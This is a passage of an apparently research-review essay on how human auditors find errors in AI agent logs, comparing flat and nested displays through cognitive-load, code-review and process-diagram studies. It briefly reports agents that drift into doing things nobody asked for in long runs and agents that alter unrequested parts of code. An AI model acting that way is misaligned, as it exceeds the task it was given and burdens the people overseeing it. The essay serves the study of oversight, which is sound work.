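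Split attention may hinder auditors less when they have a specific question to answer. In *Learning from split-attention materials*, De Koning, Rop and Paas (2020) told some students to combine a separated text and picture in their minds. These students recalled and understood more than students who had the same separated materials without the instruction, though they did no better at inferring causes. An auditor who asks "did any agent email a customer?" has in effect given herself a similar instruction and may cope well with separate panes, unlike one who is only told to "check this run". The prediction that integrated views help auditors detect more errors is therefore most plausible for open-ended audits. For specific questions, integrated views seem more likely to save time.

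### What code review adds

Like an auditor, a code reviewer keeps the material in view and looks for errors without knowing in advance what they are. The closest test of cognitive load in this setting is *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. The researchers added extra defects to one small and two large changes to a text editor, then had fifty people, nearly all professional developers, review the changes. Some defects were local, such as a wrong limit in a single condition. Others were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer had to combine several parts of the code to find them. In one, a piece of code expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but another piece supplied them in reverse order. Each piece looked fine on its own, much like B's list and C's email.

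Forty-five of the reviewers also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. For local defects it was −0.01. This fits the predictions about global questions and element interactivity better than any of the classroom results do, because it shows that working memory matters even when people can look back, and for the errors where the theory predicts it should. However, the correlation is weak, and Baum and colleagues found that the time a reviewer spent was the strongest factor. This part of the study also did not compare layouts.

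In another part of the study, every reviewer scrolled through a single stream of changes, but the researchers varied the order. The better orders kept related parts together and the worse ones scattered them, so this was nearly a comparison of an integrated view with a badly arranged flat log. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers wanted at least 60 participants but got 50, whom they had to split into three groups, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Twenty-six reviewers called the change with the worse order more complicated and 13 said the opposite, but this may only mean that scattered code is unpleasant to read.

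Length had a clearer effect. Reviewers found the reversed positions 76% of the time in the small change, which showed them 31 lines of code. They found a defect of the same type only 36% of the time in a large change of 490 lines that they reviewed first. This agrees with the prediction about run length, but Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger change overloaded reviewers or whether reviewers put less effort into it. If overload was the cause, the extra length should have affected reviewers with low memory scores more than others, but it did not do so noticeably.

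Auditors may also miss errors in long records simply because people pay less attention as they go on. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed code and were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. In Rahman and colleagues' own study of 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub, each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But comments are a poor measure of bugs caught, and files that later needed a bug fix were least common in sets of around ten files, not in the smallest sets. A fair test of run length would have to keep C's email at the same place in the log and vary only its distance from the rule. Otherwise an auditor might miss the email merely because it comes late.

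### Closeness, clutter and links

The proximity compatibility principle, a rule used by designers of aircraft displays, matches the predictions for global and local questions almost exactly. The principle is that a display should put sources of information close together when people must combine them, and apart when people need only one. Andre and Wickens (1989) tested it in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, using a display of flight measurements. Participants either judged how likely the aircraft was to stall, which required several measurements, or recalled a single value.

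Giving measurements the same colour had the effects the principle predicts, but placing them close together did not. For both tasks, the distance between relevant and irrelevant measurements mattered most. If the same is true of logs, an integrated view would help mainly by removing the other 36 events, and putting the four side by side would add little. A filter on a flat log might then work as well. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by comparing an integrated view with a full log in which the four events have the same colour.

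The prediction about links applies fairly well to checking as well as learning, since an auditor's work is largely finding things. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026) cites an older finding by Jeung and colleagues that when a picture was hard to search, spoken explanations improved learning only if something on the screen showed people where to look. A link from C's email to B's list would show an auditor where to look. But it can only help with a relation that a person or program has already recognized, so links should help more with tracing a known error to its source than with noticing a new one.

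The prediction about expertise has the least support from classroom research. Knowledgeable students can often do without one of the sources, but even an experienced auditor needs the user's rule and the contact list, because both are specific to this run. Experience may give her the habit of checking every brief against the original request. In the clock comparison mentioned earlier, Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan (2012), in *Distance Matters*, gave some participants information about how pendulum clocks work and others information about the design of cuckoo clocks. They concluded that knowledge of the subject, visual memory span and distance all affect how much people have to hold in memory.

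## Process diagrams drawn flat and with sub-processes

Business process diagrams are the closest tested parallel to nested agent records. They show the steps in a piece of work, such as handling a customer's complaint, and the rules about their order. Large diagrams have more than a hundred elements, so the people who draw them often group related steps into a sub-process. A single box replaces those steps in the main diagram, and the reader sees them on a separate sheet or by opening a window. An agent plan with sub-plans has much the same structure. Several research groups have shown people the same process in flat and nested form.

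Researchers who study process diagrams already use the split-attention effect to explain why hierarchy sometimes makes a diagram harder to understand. They needed an explanation because experiments had produced conflicting results about whether sub-processes help, and the experts who advise on using them also disagreed. Zugal and colleagues (2013) cite recommended sub-process sizes ranging from five to seven elements to as many as fifty.

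### Two effects of one box

According to Zugal and colleagues, every sub-process brings both abstraction and fragmentation. A sub-process hides detail the reader may not need, but if she does need it, she has to switch between the main diagram and the sub-process. They identify this drawback with split attention.

The example process is writing a scientific paper. In the nested diagram, a box called "Revise paper" contains three steps: reading the reviews, writing a response letter and working on the revision. To work out whether the writing has to be finished before a journal can accept the paper, a reader has to consider three steps and three rules in the nested diagram, but four steps and six rules in the flat one, because there the details of submitting the paper come between writing and acceptance.

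Now suppose the question is whether the authors can still work on the revision after the journal has accepted the paper. In the flat diagram, a single line joins the two steps and means that revision work cannot follow acceptance. In the nested diagram, the line runs to the "Revise paper" box, so the reader has to find the revision work inside the box and realize that a rule about the box applies to everything in it. An auditor makes the same inference when she recognizes that a rule the user gave to the lead agent also covers its sub-agents.

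Designers can't eliminate fragmentation by choosing better sub-processes. Someone looking for every step assigned to one role will probably have to open several boxes, however sensibly the designer divided the process. Abstraction is also only useful if there is a lot to hide. Zugal and colleagues therefore expected sub-processes to be harmful, or at best neutral, in small diagrams and more useful in large ones.

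### Nine readers and 288 questions

They tested these ideas in July 2012 with nine academics, all with at least two and a half years' experience of process modelling. The diagrams used a notation called ConDec, which the participants had studied beforehand. A ConDec diagram shows a set of possible steps and the rules that restrict them, such as "at least once" or "only after this other step", whereas most process diagrams have arrows from each step to the next.

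Zugal and colleagues took four real processes from an earlier case study and prepared a flat and a nested version of each. The nested versions had at most three sub-processes, none of which contained another. Each participant saw two processes flat and the other two nested, all on paper, and answered eight questions about each. Participants could answer four of the questions without looking inside a sub-process, so these should be easier with the nested diagram. The other four depended on the contents of a sub-process and should be easier with the flat one. Participants thought aloud throughout and rated their mental effort on a seven-point scale after each answer.

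Participants answered 140 of 144 questions correctly with the flat diagrams and 133 with the nested ones. Zugal and colleagues attributed only four of the 11 errors with nested diagrams to hierarchy itself. In those four, people misunderstood how the rules inside a sub-process related to those outside it. In another four, people had trouble combining several rules, which also happened twice with flat diagrams. The remaining three came from an ambiguous question and gaps in people's knowledge of the notation.

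The table separates the two kinds of question. Zugal and colleagues divided each effort rating by the person's average because some people give higher ratings than others. A value of 1.05 means a rating 5% above that person's average. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Kind of question | Measure | Flat | Nested | p-value |
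|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need to look inside a sub-process | Relative effort | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| | Correct answers | 99% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Depends on the contents of a sub-process | Relative effort | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.043 |
| | Correct answers | 96% | 89% | 0.12 |

The effort ratings differed in the predicted direction on both kinds of question, and both differences were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people made so few errors that the test could hardly have detected a difference unless it was large.

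The two results for effort are probably a single result counted twice. Both tests gave the same p-value, and their test statistics were 2.10 and −2.10. This would happen if the researchers divided each rating by the person's average for that diagram. Each person's eight ratings for a diagram would then average exactly 1, so if one kind of question averaged above 1, the other would average below 1 by the same amount. In that case, the experiment shows that nesting changed which questions were relatively hard, but it can't show whether nesting made either kind easier or harder in absolute terms.

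Zugal and colleagues warn other researchers that an experiment which mixes the two kinds of question may miss real effects. They concluded this after finding that flat and nested diagrams both had an average effort of 1.00 when all the questions were pooled. The warning is sensible, but the averages are poor evidence for it, because the same arithmetic would have made them equal whatever the participants had felt.

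The sample was also small, with only nine people. The tests treated 36 averages, four from each person, as if they came from 36 different people. Answers from one person are often related, so the data provide less information than the tests assume, and the p-value of 0.043 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The results fit the prediction that a nested view does no harm on local questions (the third in the earlier list), but only weakly support it.

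### An error that the boxes encouraged

One of the mistakes shows in detail how fragmentation can mislead a careful reader. The process was software development, and the participants had to say whether "Write code" must happen before "Merge fix". The two steps were in different sub-processes. To answer correctly, a reader had to combine three facts:

1. "Write code" is inside a box called "Apply TDD", and "Merge fix" is inside a box called "Work with production software". (TDD is test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it.)
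2. On the main diagram, "Apply TDD" has to happen before "Work with production software" can start.
3. Inside "Apply TDD", somebody has to write a test and run the tests, but nobody has to write any code.

The third fact makes the statement false, because a team could write a test, run it and then merge a fix without writing code. One participant found both steps, saw that the first box came before the second and answered yes. This person got 29 of 32 questions right across the experiment, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the mistake.

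The reader had treated the order of the boxes as the order of particular steps inside them. The same mistake is easy to make with a tree of sub-agents. If a sub-agent labelled "test the script" finishes before one labelled "send the notices" starts, the overview suggests that the script passed its tests before any notices went out. But the first sub-agent may have written a test and never run it, and an auditor who trusts the labels has no reason to open the branch and check.

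Combining facts from two levels isn't always this hard. Another question was how often a teacher could carry out the step "Decide on teaching method". The rules required this step exactly once within "Prepare lessons", which also had to happen exactly once. One participant said, "One times one is one". The difficulty caused by fragmentation therefore seems to depend on how hard the facts are to combine as well as how far apart they are, which agrees with the fourth prediction, about element interactivity. However, these are single cases, and nobody systematically varied the number of facts.

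### Small diagrams and large ones

Before answering the questions about each diagram, the participants described what the process was for. On the two smaller processes, this took more effort with the nested version (1.72 times the average for a question) than with the flat one (1.43). On the two larger processes, it took more effort with the flat version (1.93) than with the nested one (1.55). Zugal and colleagues had expected this reversal but report no significance test for it, and each figure is an average of only nine ratings.

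One of the larger diagrams showed how a company that sells electronic devices organizes its work. The nested version had sub-processes for supervising apprentices, receiving goods and handling complaints. Everyone who saw the flat version eventually noticed the same three groups of steps, but on average they first mentioned them 62% of the way through their descriptions, compared with 17% for readers of the nested version. Part of this difference is trivial, because the nested diagram named the groups, while readers of the flat diagram had to work them out themselves.

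Nothing similar happened with the other large process. Zugal and colleagues suggest that its rules mostly put the steps in order, so people could follow it from beginning to end without dividing it up. A chronological log also gives the reader a sequence to follow. The overview may therefore add less to a log of one agent than to a log that interleaves events from several sub-agents.

The recordings also show people hiding irrelevant information themselves, by putting aside sheets of the nested diagrams and covering parts of the flat ones with a hand. This suggests that some of the benefit of abstraction doesn't require a hierarchy, so a flat log with a good filter might provide it too.

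### Finding the parts and combining them

*On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation* (Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber, 2024) used eye tracking to measure how long people took to find the relevant parts of a divided diagram and how long they took to work out an answer. The 46 participants studied how a port handles shipping containers. The process had 41 activities in six separate diagrams, or fragments, and the software showed only one file at a time.

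Each participant judged eight statements about pairs of activities, for example that one had to come before the other or that both could happen in parallel. In four statements the two activities were in the same fragment, which makes them local questions. In the other four they were in different fragments, which makes them global. The averages were:

| Measure | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 0.74 |
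| Total time | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Search time | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Inference time | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Difficulty rating (0 to 4) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because participants judged each statement correct or incorrect and could score about 0.5 by guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 96% of the local questions but only 48% of the global ones. Of the 46 participants, 29 did worse on the global questions than on the local ones, and none did better. Measurements of their pupils and of how long their eyes rested on one spot also indicated a higher load.

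Schreiber and colleagues defined search as the time until a participant had looked at both named activities, and inference as the remaining time. By this measure, global questions took about 70 seconds longer, and 53 of those seconds were inference. On this definition, people spent most of the extra time working out how the activities were related after they had found them. The search and inference times don't add up exactly to the total because the eye tracker failed for two people.

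Some of that time may have been spent on more searching. Schreiber and colleagues also calculated the entropy of people's gaze, which is higher when their eyes move less predictably among many parts of the display. On local questions it fell from 3.94 during search to 3.15 during inference, as expected if people had found what they needed. On global questions it stayed about the same, at 4.65 and 4.71. People were apparently still looking widely after they had found both activities, perhaps for whatever connected them. The researchers had told participants to find the two activities before considering how they were related, so the two phases may be less distinct in ordinary work.

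The result suggests that taking auditors straight to the right events may solve only a small part of the problem. In the constructed run, a button that opened C's email and B's contact list would save some searching, but the auditor would still have to go back and forth between them and discover that the user's rule also mattered. Schreiber and colleagues propose links between fragments as a remedy but note that there is little evidence about how much these help readers. The seventh prediction, about links, is therefore still untested in this field.

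A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no flat version, so it compares different questions about one display, whereas the predictions compare different displays. The global questions may also have been harder because arrows show the order of activities only within a fragment, and the reader has to work out how fragments connect from the state of shared objects. In one fragment, for example, a worker loads a container onto a forklift truck, which changes the container's state to "lifted", and another fragment can begin only when a container is in that state. This kind of reasoning might well have made people slower and less accurate even with all six fragments on one large sheet.

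The researchers matched the questions in other respects. Every statement named two activities, and both sets used the same four kinds of relation. But measuring how much of the difference was due to fragmentation would require asking the same questions about a flat version of the same process.

The fragments were also equals, with no main diagram above them. Schreiber and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to hierarchies because a division into equal parts is more flexible. Earlier research gives some reason for doubt. *Exploring Comprehension Strategies of Modular Process Models* (2024) cites one study in which people found such a division easier to understand than a hierarchy, and two in which it had negative effects. An agent trace falls between the two arrangements because it has a hierarchy, but its sub-agents often affect one another through shared files or, in the constructed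 run, a contact list.

### Two hundred readers of large diagrams

The largest of these experiments did compare flat and nested versions, and its results fit the theory less well. Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups*, used two quality-management processes from a multinational company, each with more than 120 elements and 14 or 15 sub-processes. The readers were 60 of the company's employees and 140 graduate students.

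The diagrams came in three forms. One was flat, and another was flat with a labelled frame around each group of related steps. The third collapsed the sub-processes into boxes, and the reader had to look at their contents separately. Each participant saw the two processes in different forms and answered nine multiple-choice questions about each. The average scores were 5.59 for the flat diagrams, 5.48 for those with frames and 5.17 for those with collapsed sub-processes. Differences of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

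The results are more surprising when the questions are divided by where the answer was. Three of the nine questions about each process needed only the main diagram, three needed only the contents of one sub-process, and three needed both. (Turetken and colleagues call the first kind "global", although only the last kind requires several parts together.) The three forms did not differ significantly on the questions that needed both (p = 0.69), where split attention should do the most harm, or on the main-diagram questions. The collapsed version did significantly worse only on the questions about a single sub-process.

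This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. A question about one sub-process is local, so a nested view should do no harm. Turetken and colleagues suggest that browsing made the task harder, or that readers needed to see the steps in context to understand them. Browsing could well have taken a lot of effort, since a reader first had to work out which of 14 or 15 boxes held the answer. Turetken and colleagues do not report which boxes people opened, so the result doesn't settle the third prediction. It does at least show that a question isn't necessarily easy when its answer is all in one place.

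The lack of a difference on questions that needed both levels is harder to interpret. With only three questions per diagram, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The collapsed version also came in two formats. Half the participants worked on paper and had to find each sub-process on a separate sheet, while the other half used a computer, where the sub-process popped up when they moved the pointer over its box. Similar pop-ups did well in the classroom experiments. If the paper sheets caused split attention and the pop-ups did not, averaging the two would have hidden part of the effect. Turetken and colleagues do not report the results for each combination.

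The speed results don't support the theory either. People gave about 46 correct answers per hour with collapsed sub-processes, 45 with flat diagrams and 41 with framed ones, but these differences were not significant. People did rate the flat diagrams easier to understand than the collapsed version, with averages of 21.1 and 19.1 on a scale from 4 to 28.

Turetken and colleagues recommend frames over separate sub-processes when people need to understand the diagram well. A frame labels a group of steps without hiding them, much as a flat log might give each sub-agent its own colour. Frames seem to avoid the harm that collapsing steps into sub-processes did on local questions, but people with framed diagrams scored no better than people with plain flat ones. If the same holds for logs, colouring events by sub-agent would do little by itself to help auditors find errors.

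The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that size decides whether flat or nested diagrams work better. These diagrams were large by the standards of the field, yet the flat versions did at least as well as the nested ones. That doesn't directly contradict the reversal that Zugal and colleagues saw, because they measured the effort of describing a whole process, while Turetken and colleagues measured correct answers to particular questions. An overview may help people understand what a large process is about without helping them check its details. The fifth prediction, that longer runs make flat logs worse for finding global errors, gets some support from the first experiment but not from the second, and neither varied length while keeping everything else the same.

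### Why the earlier results conflict

*Factors influencing the understandability of process models* (Dikici, Turetken and Demirors, 2018) reviewed 45 experiments and found inconsistent evidence on several factors. Experiments on hierarchy are one example. Reijers and colleagues gave 28 consultants two real processes in flat and nested form. The layout made no difference for the first process, but they understood the second better when it was nested. The researchers thought this might be because the second had more sub-processes. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues (2009) ran a series of experiments on statecharts, which show the states a piece of software can be in. Hierarchy had either no significant effect or different effects in different experiments.

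*Investigating the Effects of Modularization in Business Process Models*, from Ulm University, used a survey and an eye-tracking study to compare hierarchies with other ways of dividing a diagram. The only significant difference was that survey participants reported more intrinsic load with hierarchies. Since intrinsic load should not depend on layout, this result may reflect the difficulty of separating kinds of load in a questionnaire more than any effect of hierarchies.

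Zugal and colleagues think the results conflict because experiments that favoured hierarchy probably asked mostly questions that abstraction makes easier, while those that favoured flat diagrams probably asked mostly questions that fragmentation makes harder. This is plausible, but they did not classify the earlier experiments' questions to check. Turetken and colleagues did separate their questions by type, and found that hierarchy did harm on a type where the theory doesn't predict it. The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis, though it has become common in the field.

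How well a diagram is divided may also matter. Johannsen and colleagues (2014) found that people understood nested diagrams better when the diagrams followed five rules for dividing a system than when they broke them. Two of these rules are that closely related things belong in the same part and that parts should have few connections between them. Dividing a system this way leaves fewer questions that involve more than one part, so it should reduce fragmentation.

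Agent systems don't necessarily divide their work this way, since their branches are meant to help the model rather than a human reader. A poorly divided run might be confusing in a nested view even if a well-divided run of the same length is clear.

The depth of the hierarchy is another unknown. The diagrams that Zugal and colleagues used had only one level of sub-processes. Claude Code can have up to three layers of sub-agents, so an auditor may face deeper nesting. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues found that people understood statecharts less well as nesting became deeper, and Turetken and colleagues mention two later studies that confirm this.

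### From diagrams to agent records

In the flat diagram of the paper-writing process, a line joins "Get acceptance" to "Work on revision", however far apart they are on the page. For a question about those two steps, the diagram therefore works like an integrated view. A flat log has no such line between the user's rule at event 1 and the email at event 33. The flat diagrams were relatively easy to use for questions about the contents of sub-processes, but this is better evidence for the first prediction, that integrated views help with global questions, than for any advantage of flat logs.

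This also affects the second prediction, that the better layout depends on how far apart the related events are. Zugal and colleagues found that the better layout may depend on the question, which fits the general idea. But chronological order plays no part in a process diagram, and none of these experiments varied the distance between related steps.

The tasks also differed from auditing. Participants answered specific questions and did not have to notice that something was wrong. In Schreiber and colleagues' experiment, the question named the two activities to look for. In *Exploring Comprehension Strategies of Modular Process Models*, 25 participants saw flat diagrams, diagrams with groups and diagrams with sub-processes, and only had to find a single named activity, such as "Buy flowers". An auditor with an open-ended task usually has no such name to search for, so these experiments may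 underestimate how often she would miss an error that spans several branches.

They are more directly relevant to someone who reviews a plan before the agent carries it out. Like a process diagram, a plan describes what should happen and in what order, and it is usually much shorter than a log. A reviewer may also have specific questions, such as whether any notice can go out before someone has checked the list of recipients. If the plan has one box for preparing the list and another for sending the notices, she has to open the first box to see whether the check is a required step, like the reader who looked for "Write code".

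## What the reviewer's expertise changes

An integrated layout may help only people who know little about the subject. This is an example of expertise reversal, in which a presentation that helps novices can stop helping people who know the subject, or even hurt them. If this also applies to auditors, an experienced one may need a different display from a newcomer, and may cope better when related events are far apart.

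### Trainees who outgrew the text

*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1998) reports three experiments with trade trainees who were learning about electrical circuits. The experiments compared circuit diagrams that had explanatory text written into them with diagrams that had no text. The researchers expected beginners to need the text and to do best when it was inside the diagram. More experienced trainees might understand the diagram without help, in which case the text would only give them more to read. As predicted, the best design changed from the integrated diagram and text to the diagram alone as the trainees' knowledge grew.

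On this account, the text becomes redundant once a trainee can understand the diagram by itself, however many hours of training that takes, because the text then repeats what she already knows.

The explanation depends on how stored knowledge changes the load on working memory. A common circuit for starting a motor has a start button, a stop button, a coil, and a contact that keeps the current flowing after someone releases the start button. A beginner has to keep in mind all four parts and the path of the current between them. An electrician recognizes the whole circuit as a motor starter, which takes up one place in her working memory. A note explaining what the contact does only adds to her load.

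Later research supports the general pattern. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while knowledgeable learners did better with less, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable learner given less support would outscore about two-thirds of those given more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. These figures cover many kinds of teaching support, so they don't measure how much an expert gains or loses when a designer moves text closer to a diagram.

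In this research, an "expert" is someone who can do a particular kind of task fluently, and may be a trainee only a few months into a course.

### Explanations and facts

Expertise can make an explanation redundant, but the facts of an agent run are new to everyone. Suppose an integrated view of the constructed run shows the user's rule, the brief, the contact list and the email together, with a note that sub-agents don't see the user's conversation. The note helps a newcomer understand why the rule had to be in the brief. An experienced auditor already knows this and might do better without the note, but she needs the four events as much as the newcomer does. Expertise reversal is therefore a reason to let experts turn off explanations, but not to separate the events again.

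It does suggest why an expert might prefer a nested view with the detail closed. She knows roughly what a sub-agent does when its task is to correct invoices, so one labelled row can stand for ten events. In a flat log, she would have to scroll past all ten. A newcomer may have to open the branch to learn what such a task involves. But an expert who reads only the row could miss an error, because the row would look the same if sub-agent A had corrected the wrong invoices.

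### Three kinds of knowledge

An auditor can be an expert in one area and a novice in another. One area is the subject of the task, such as billing, tax law or a programming language. Another is the agent system, including how agents pass on instructions and what they tend to get wrong. A third is the log format, meaning what each entry records and leaves out.

The constructed run calls for all three. The matches below follow from how the run works, and no experiment has tested them.

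| What the auditor has to notice | Kind of knowledge | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The contact list consists of customers | Subject | Which names belong to customers and which to account managers |
| The brief should have repeated the user's rule | Agent system | A sub-agent normally starts without the user's conversation |
| The email went to the people on B's list | Log format | The entry names only a file, so the recipients are in the event that created it |

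A billing manager might recognize the customers' names at once and find the error, but blame the wrong agent because she assumes B saw the rule and ignored it. An engineer who knows the system well might read the brief first and see that the rule is missing, but not realize that the people on the list are customers.

Finding a local error often takes only one kind of expertise, either in the subject matter or in the agent system. Someone who knows tax law can spot a wrong rate in a single calculation without knowing how the agents divided the work. To see that a test command failed, an auditor mainly needs to know how the log records failures. Finding errors that span several branches is more likely to require knowledge of the agent system, because these errors often arise where one agent hands work to another.

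Knowledge of the subject can also mislead. *An Empirical Review of the Connection Between Model Viewer Characteristics* (Mendling, Recker and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which people understood the order of steps in a process diagram less well when the diagram included information about its subject. This may be because readers fill in what normally happens instead of following the lines. An auditor who knows that her company always checks a mailing list before using it may assume that the agents did so.

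### How experienced developers check agents

Software developers have had more practice at checking agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week for work, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience.

The interviews revealed four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete (a priori control). They worked out a plan with the agent (co-planning), watched it work (real-time monitoring) and checked the result (post hoc review). They talked most about checking results and rarely watched the agent at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy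 to check afterwards.

Some developers had learned from earlier failures what to look for. One had found that an agent might make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it and decide differently a few hours later. This is a global error, since each decision may be reasonable by itself. A reviewer who has seen it before knows to compare the parts. Another developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began to do things the developer had never asked for, which is a reason to read the end of a long log especially carefully. Auditors with this kind of experience know which events to compare, which they couldn't learn from the layout alone.

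The same developers had trouble with code they had not written, a problem Dhanorkar and colleagues call cognitive distance. One developer wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. The developers knew programming and the tools well, but they did not know this particular code as they would have if they had written it. When they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

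A user who plans the work with the agent probably regains some of this knowledge. In the constructed run, the user who wrote the rule about customers would remember it without looking at event 1, so when she reached the email she would need to keep two facts from the log in mind instead of three. An outside auditor would need to keep all three in mind, so the same display may be adequate for her but not for the auditor.

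Experienced developers sometimes leave the detail closed. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and added that the steps in between didn't matter. Reading only the plan is quick, but a reviewer who did so would miss the error in the constructed run if the plan said "notify the account managers", because that is what the user wanted. The interviews didn't measure how many errors developers miss, so they don't show that experts can safely skip the detail.

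Developers who lacked knowledge of the subject tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language new to that developer a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". All the code was open, so the difficulty had nothing to do with split attention, and a better layout would not have supplied the missing knowledge of Go.

The sample was narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all were heavy users at well-resourced firms. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

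### Whether experience reduces the cost of separation

The sixth prediction was that auditors who know the agent system well should lose less from separation than newcomers. The eye-tracking study of the container port suggests that knowing the format, at least, doesn't remove the loss. Of the 46 people Schreiber and colleagues tested, 22 rated their familiarity with the diagram notation at 5 or more out of 7, and 19 rated it at 3 or less. All but two of the 46 took longer on the global questions than on the local ones, including at least 20 of the 22 who rated themselves most familiar with the notation. Forty-three people found the global questions harder, and nobody found them easier.

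But experience may still have reduced the effect. Schreiber and colleagues report that the pattern held for the vast majority of participants whatever their background, but they do not compare its size between experienced and inexperienced people. The groups were also less different than their ratings suggest, because everyone had studied a field related to information systems and had training in the notation just before the experiment. The diagrams used everyday terms so that knowledge of ports would matter less, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of expertise in what a diagram describes.

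Mendling and colleagues tested the role of experience directly, with 333 students and 197 practitioners. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions about each of five process diagrams, in which letters replaced the names of the steps. Some diagrams were tidy, while in the others lines crossed and related steps were further apart.

A seven-question test of how process diagrams work was the best predictor of correct answers. Depending on the diagram, it accounted for 6% to 12% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained. How much people had worked with such diagrams in the past year also predicted their scores on four of the five diagrams, but accounted for 2% at most. The number of years since they had started working with them, and their days of training and self-study in the past year, did not predict scores. Whether someone was a student or a practitioner also made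 no difference once the analysis accounted for these other factors.

People's ratings of their own familiarity with the notation were also related to their scores, but this result is hard to interpret. Students had higher familiarity scores than practitioners, although practitioners used diagrams more and did slightly better on the knowledge test. Either self-ratings are a poor measure of familiarity, or higher scores on the scale meant less familiarity.

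The tidy layout improved accuracy on four of the five diagrams. If knowledge protects people from a bad layout, those who knew more should have gained less from the tidy one, but there was little sign of this. Mendling and colleagues tested whether each of five traits changed the effect of layout on each of the five diagrams. Only two of these 25 tests were significant, when chance would produce about one, and neither involved participants' scores on the knowledge test.

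This is weak evidence against the sixth prediction. Experts should lose less partly because they know where to look, but in this experiment the software highlighted the steps each question was about, so nobody had to search for them. Each diagram was also a single picture, and the untidy versions differed from the tidy ones in several ways besides distance.

An earlier experiment gives the prediction some support. According to Mendling and colleagues' review, Reijers and colleagues (2011) found that syntax highlighting, which uses colour to mark related parts of a diagram, improved novices' accuracy but not experts'. The experts could presumably see the connections without the colour. An auditor who knows the log format may gain little from a link between a tool call and its result, because she can already match them. She could still gain from a link between C's email and B's list, because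 that connection is specific to this run.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Some of what an auditor learns lasts much longer than the rest. A company's billing rules may stay the same for years, and a shared standard such as OpenTelemetry should slow changes in log formats. Knowledge of the agent system goes out of date sooner, because AI companies replace their models every few months and also change the software around them. A developer who learned in 2025 that an agent drifts from its task after half an hour may look in the wrong place when a newer agent fails.

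Mendling and colleagues' results suggest that employers should choose auditors more for what they know now than for how long they have done the job. A short test on the current system might be more informative than a count of years. This is an inference from diagrams whose notation hardly changed, but seniority is likely to be an even worse guide when the system keeps changing.

Experience helps an auditor even though every run is new. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, because they recognize familiar groups of pieces. They keep a smaller advantage even when the pieces are shuffled at random, probably because a few familiar groups still occur by chance. Agent runs are far from random and contain many recurring sequences, such as a failed search followed by a reworded one, which an experienced auditor can remember as single items. But she may never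 have seen the combination of events that makes up an error.

Experience could help an auditor most by teaching her specific questions to ask, such as whether each brief repeated the user's limits. But she can learn such questions only from errors she finds out about. A developer often learns that he has missed something when the program breaks, but an auditor who approves a faulty run may never hear about it. She could read hundreds of logs without getting better at finding the kinds of errors she misses.

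## Three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent

Researchers can find out which errors people miss by checking the same runs themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used this method with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

One panel of Magentic-UI lists the task, the steps of the agent's plan and, under each step, the actions the agent took. A user can collapse a step into a short summary. Another panel shows the browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. This trace is therefore nested, although its branches are the steps of one plan rather than the logs of separate sub-agents. None of the studies compared the nested trace with a flat one, so they don't test nesting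 directly. They do show which errors people miss in a real agent's trace, and what happens when a new display rearranges it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. Some people noticed a problem but couldn't fix it or didn't mind it, so these figures don't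 measure how often people overlooked errors.

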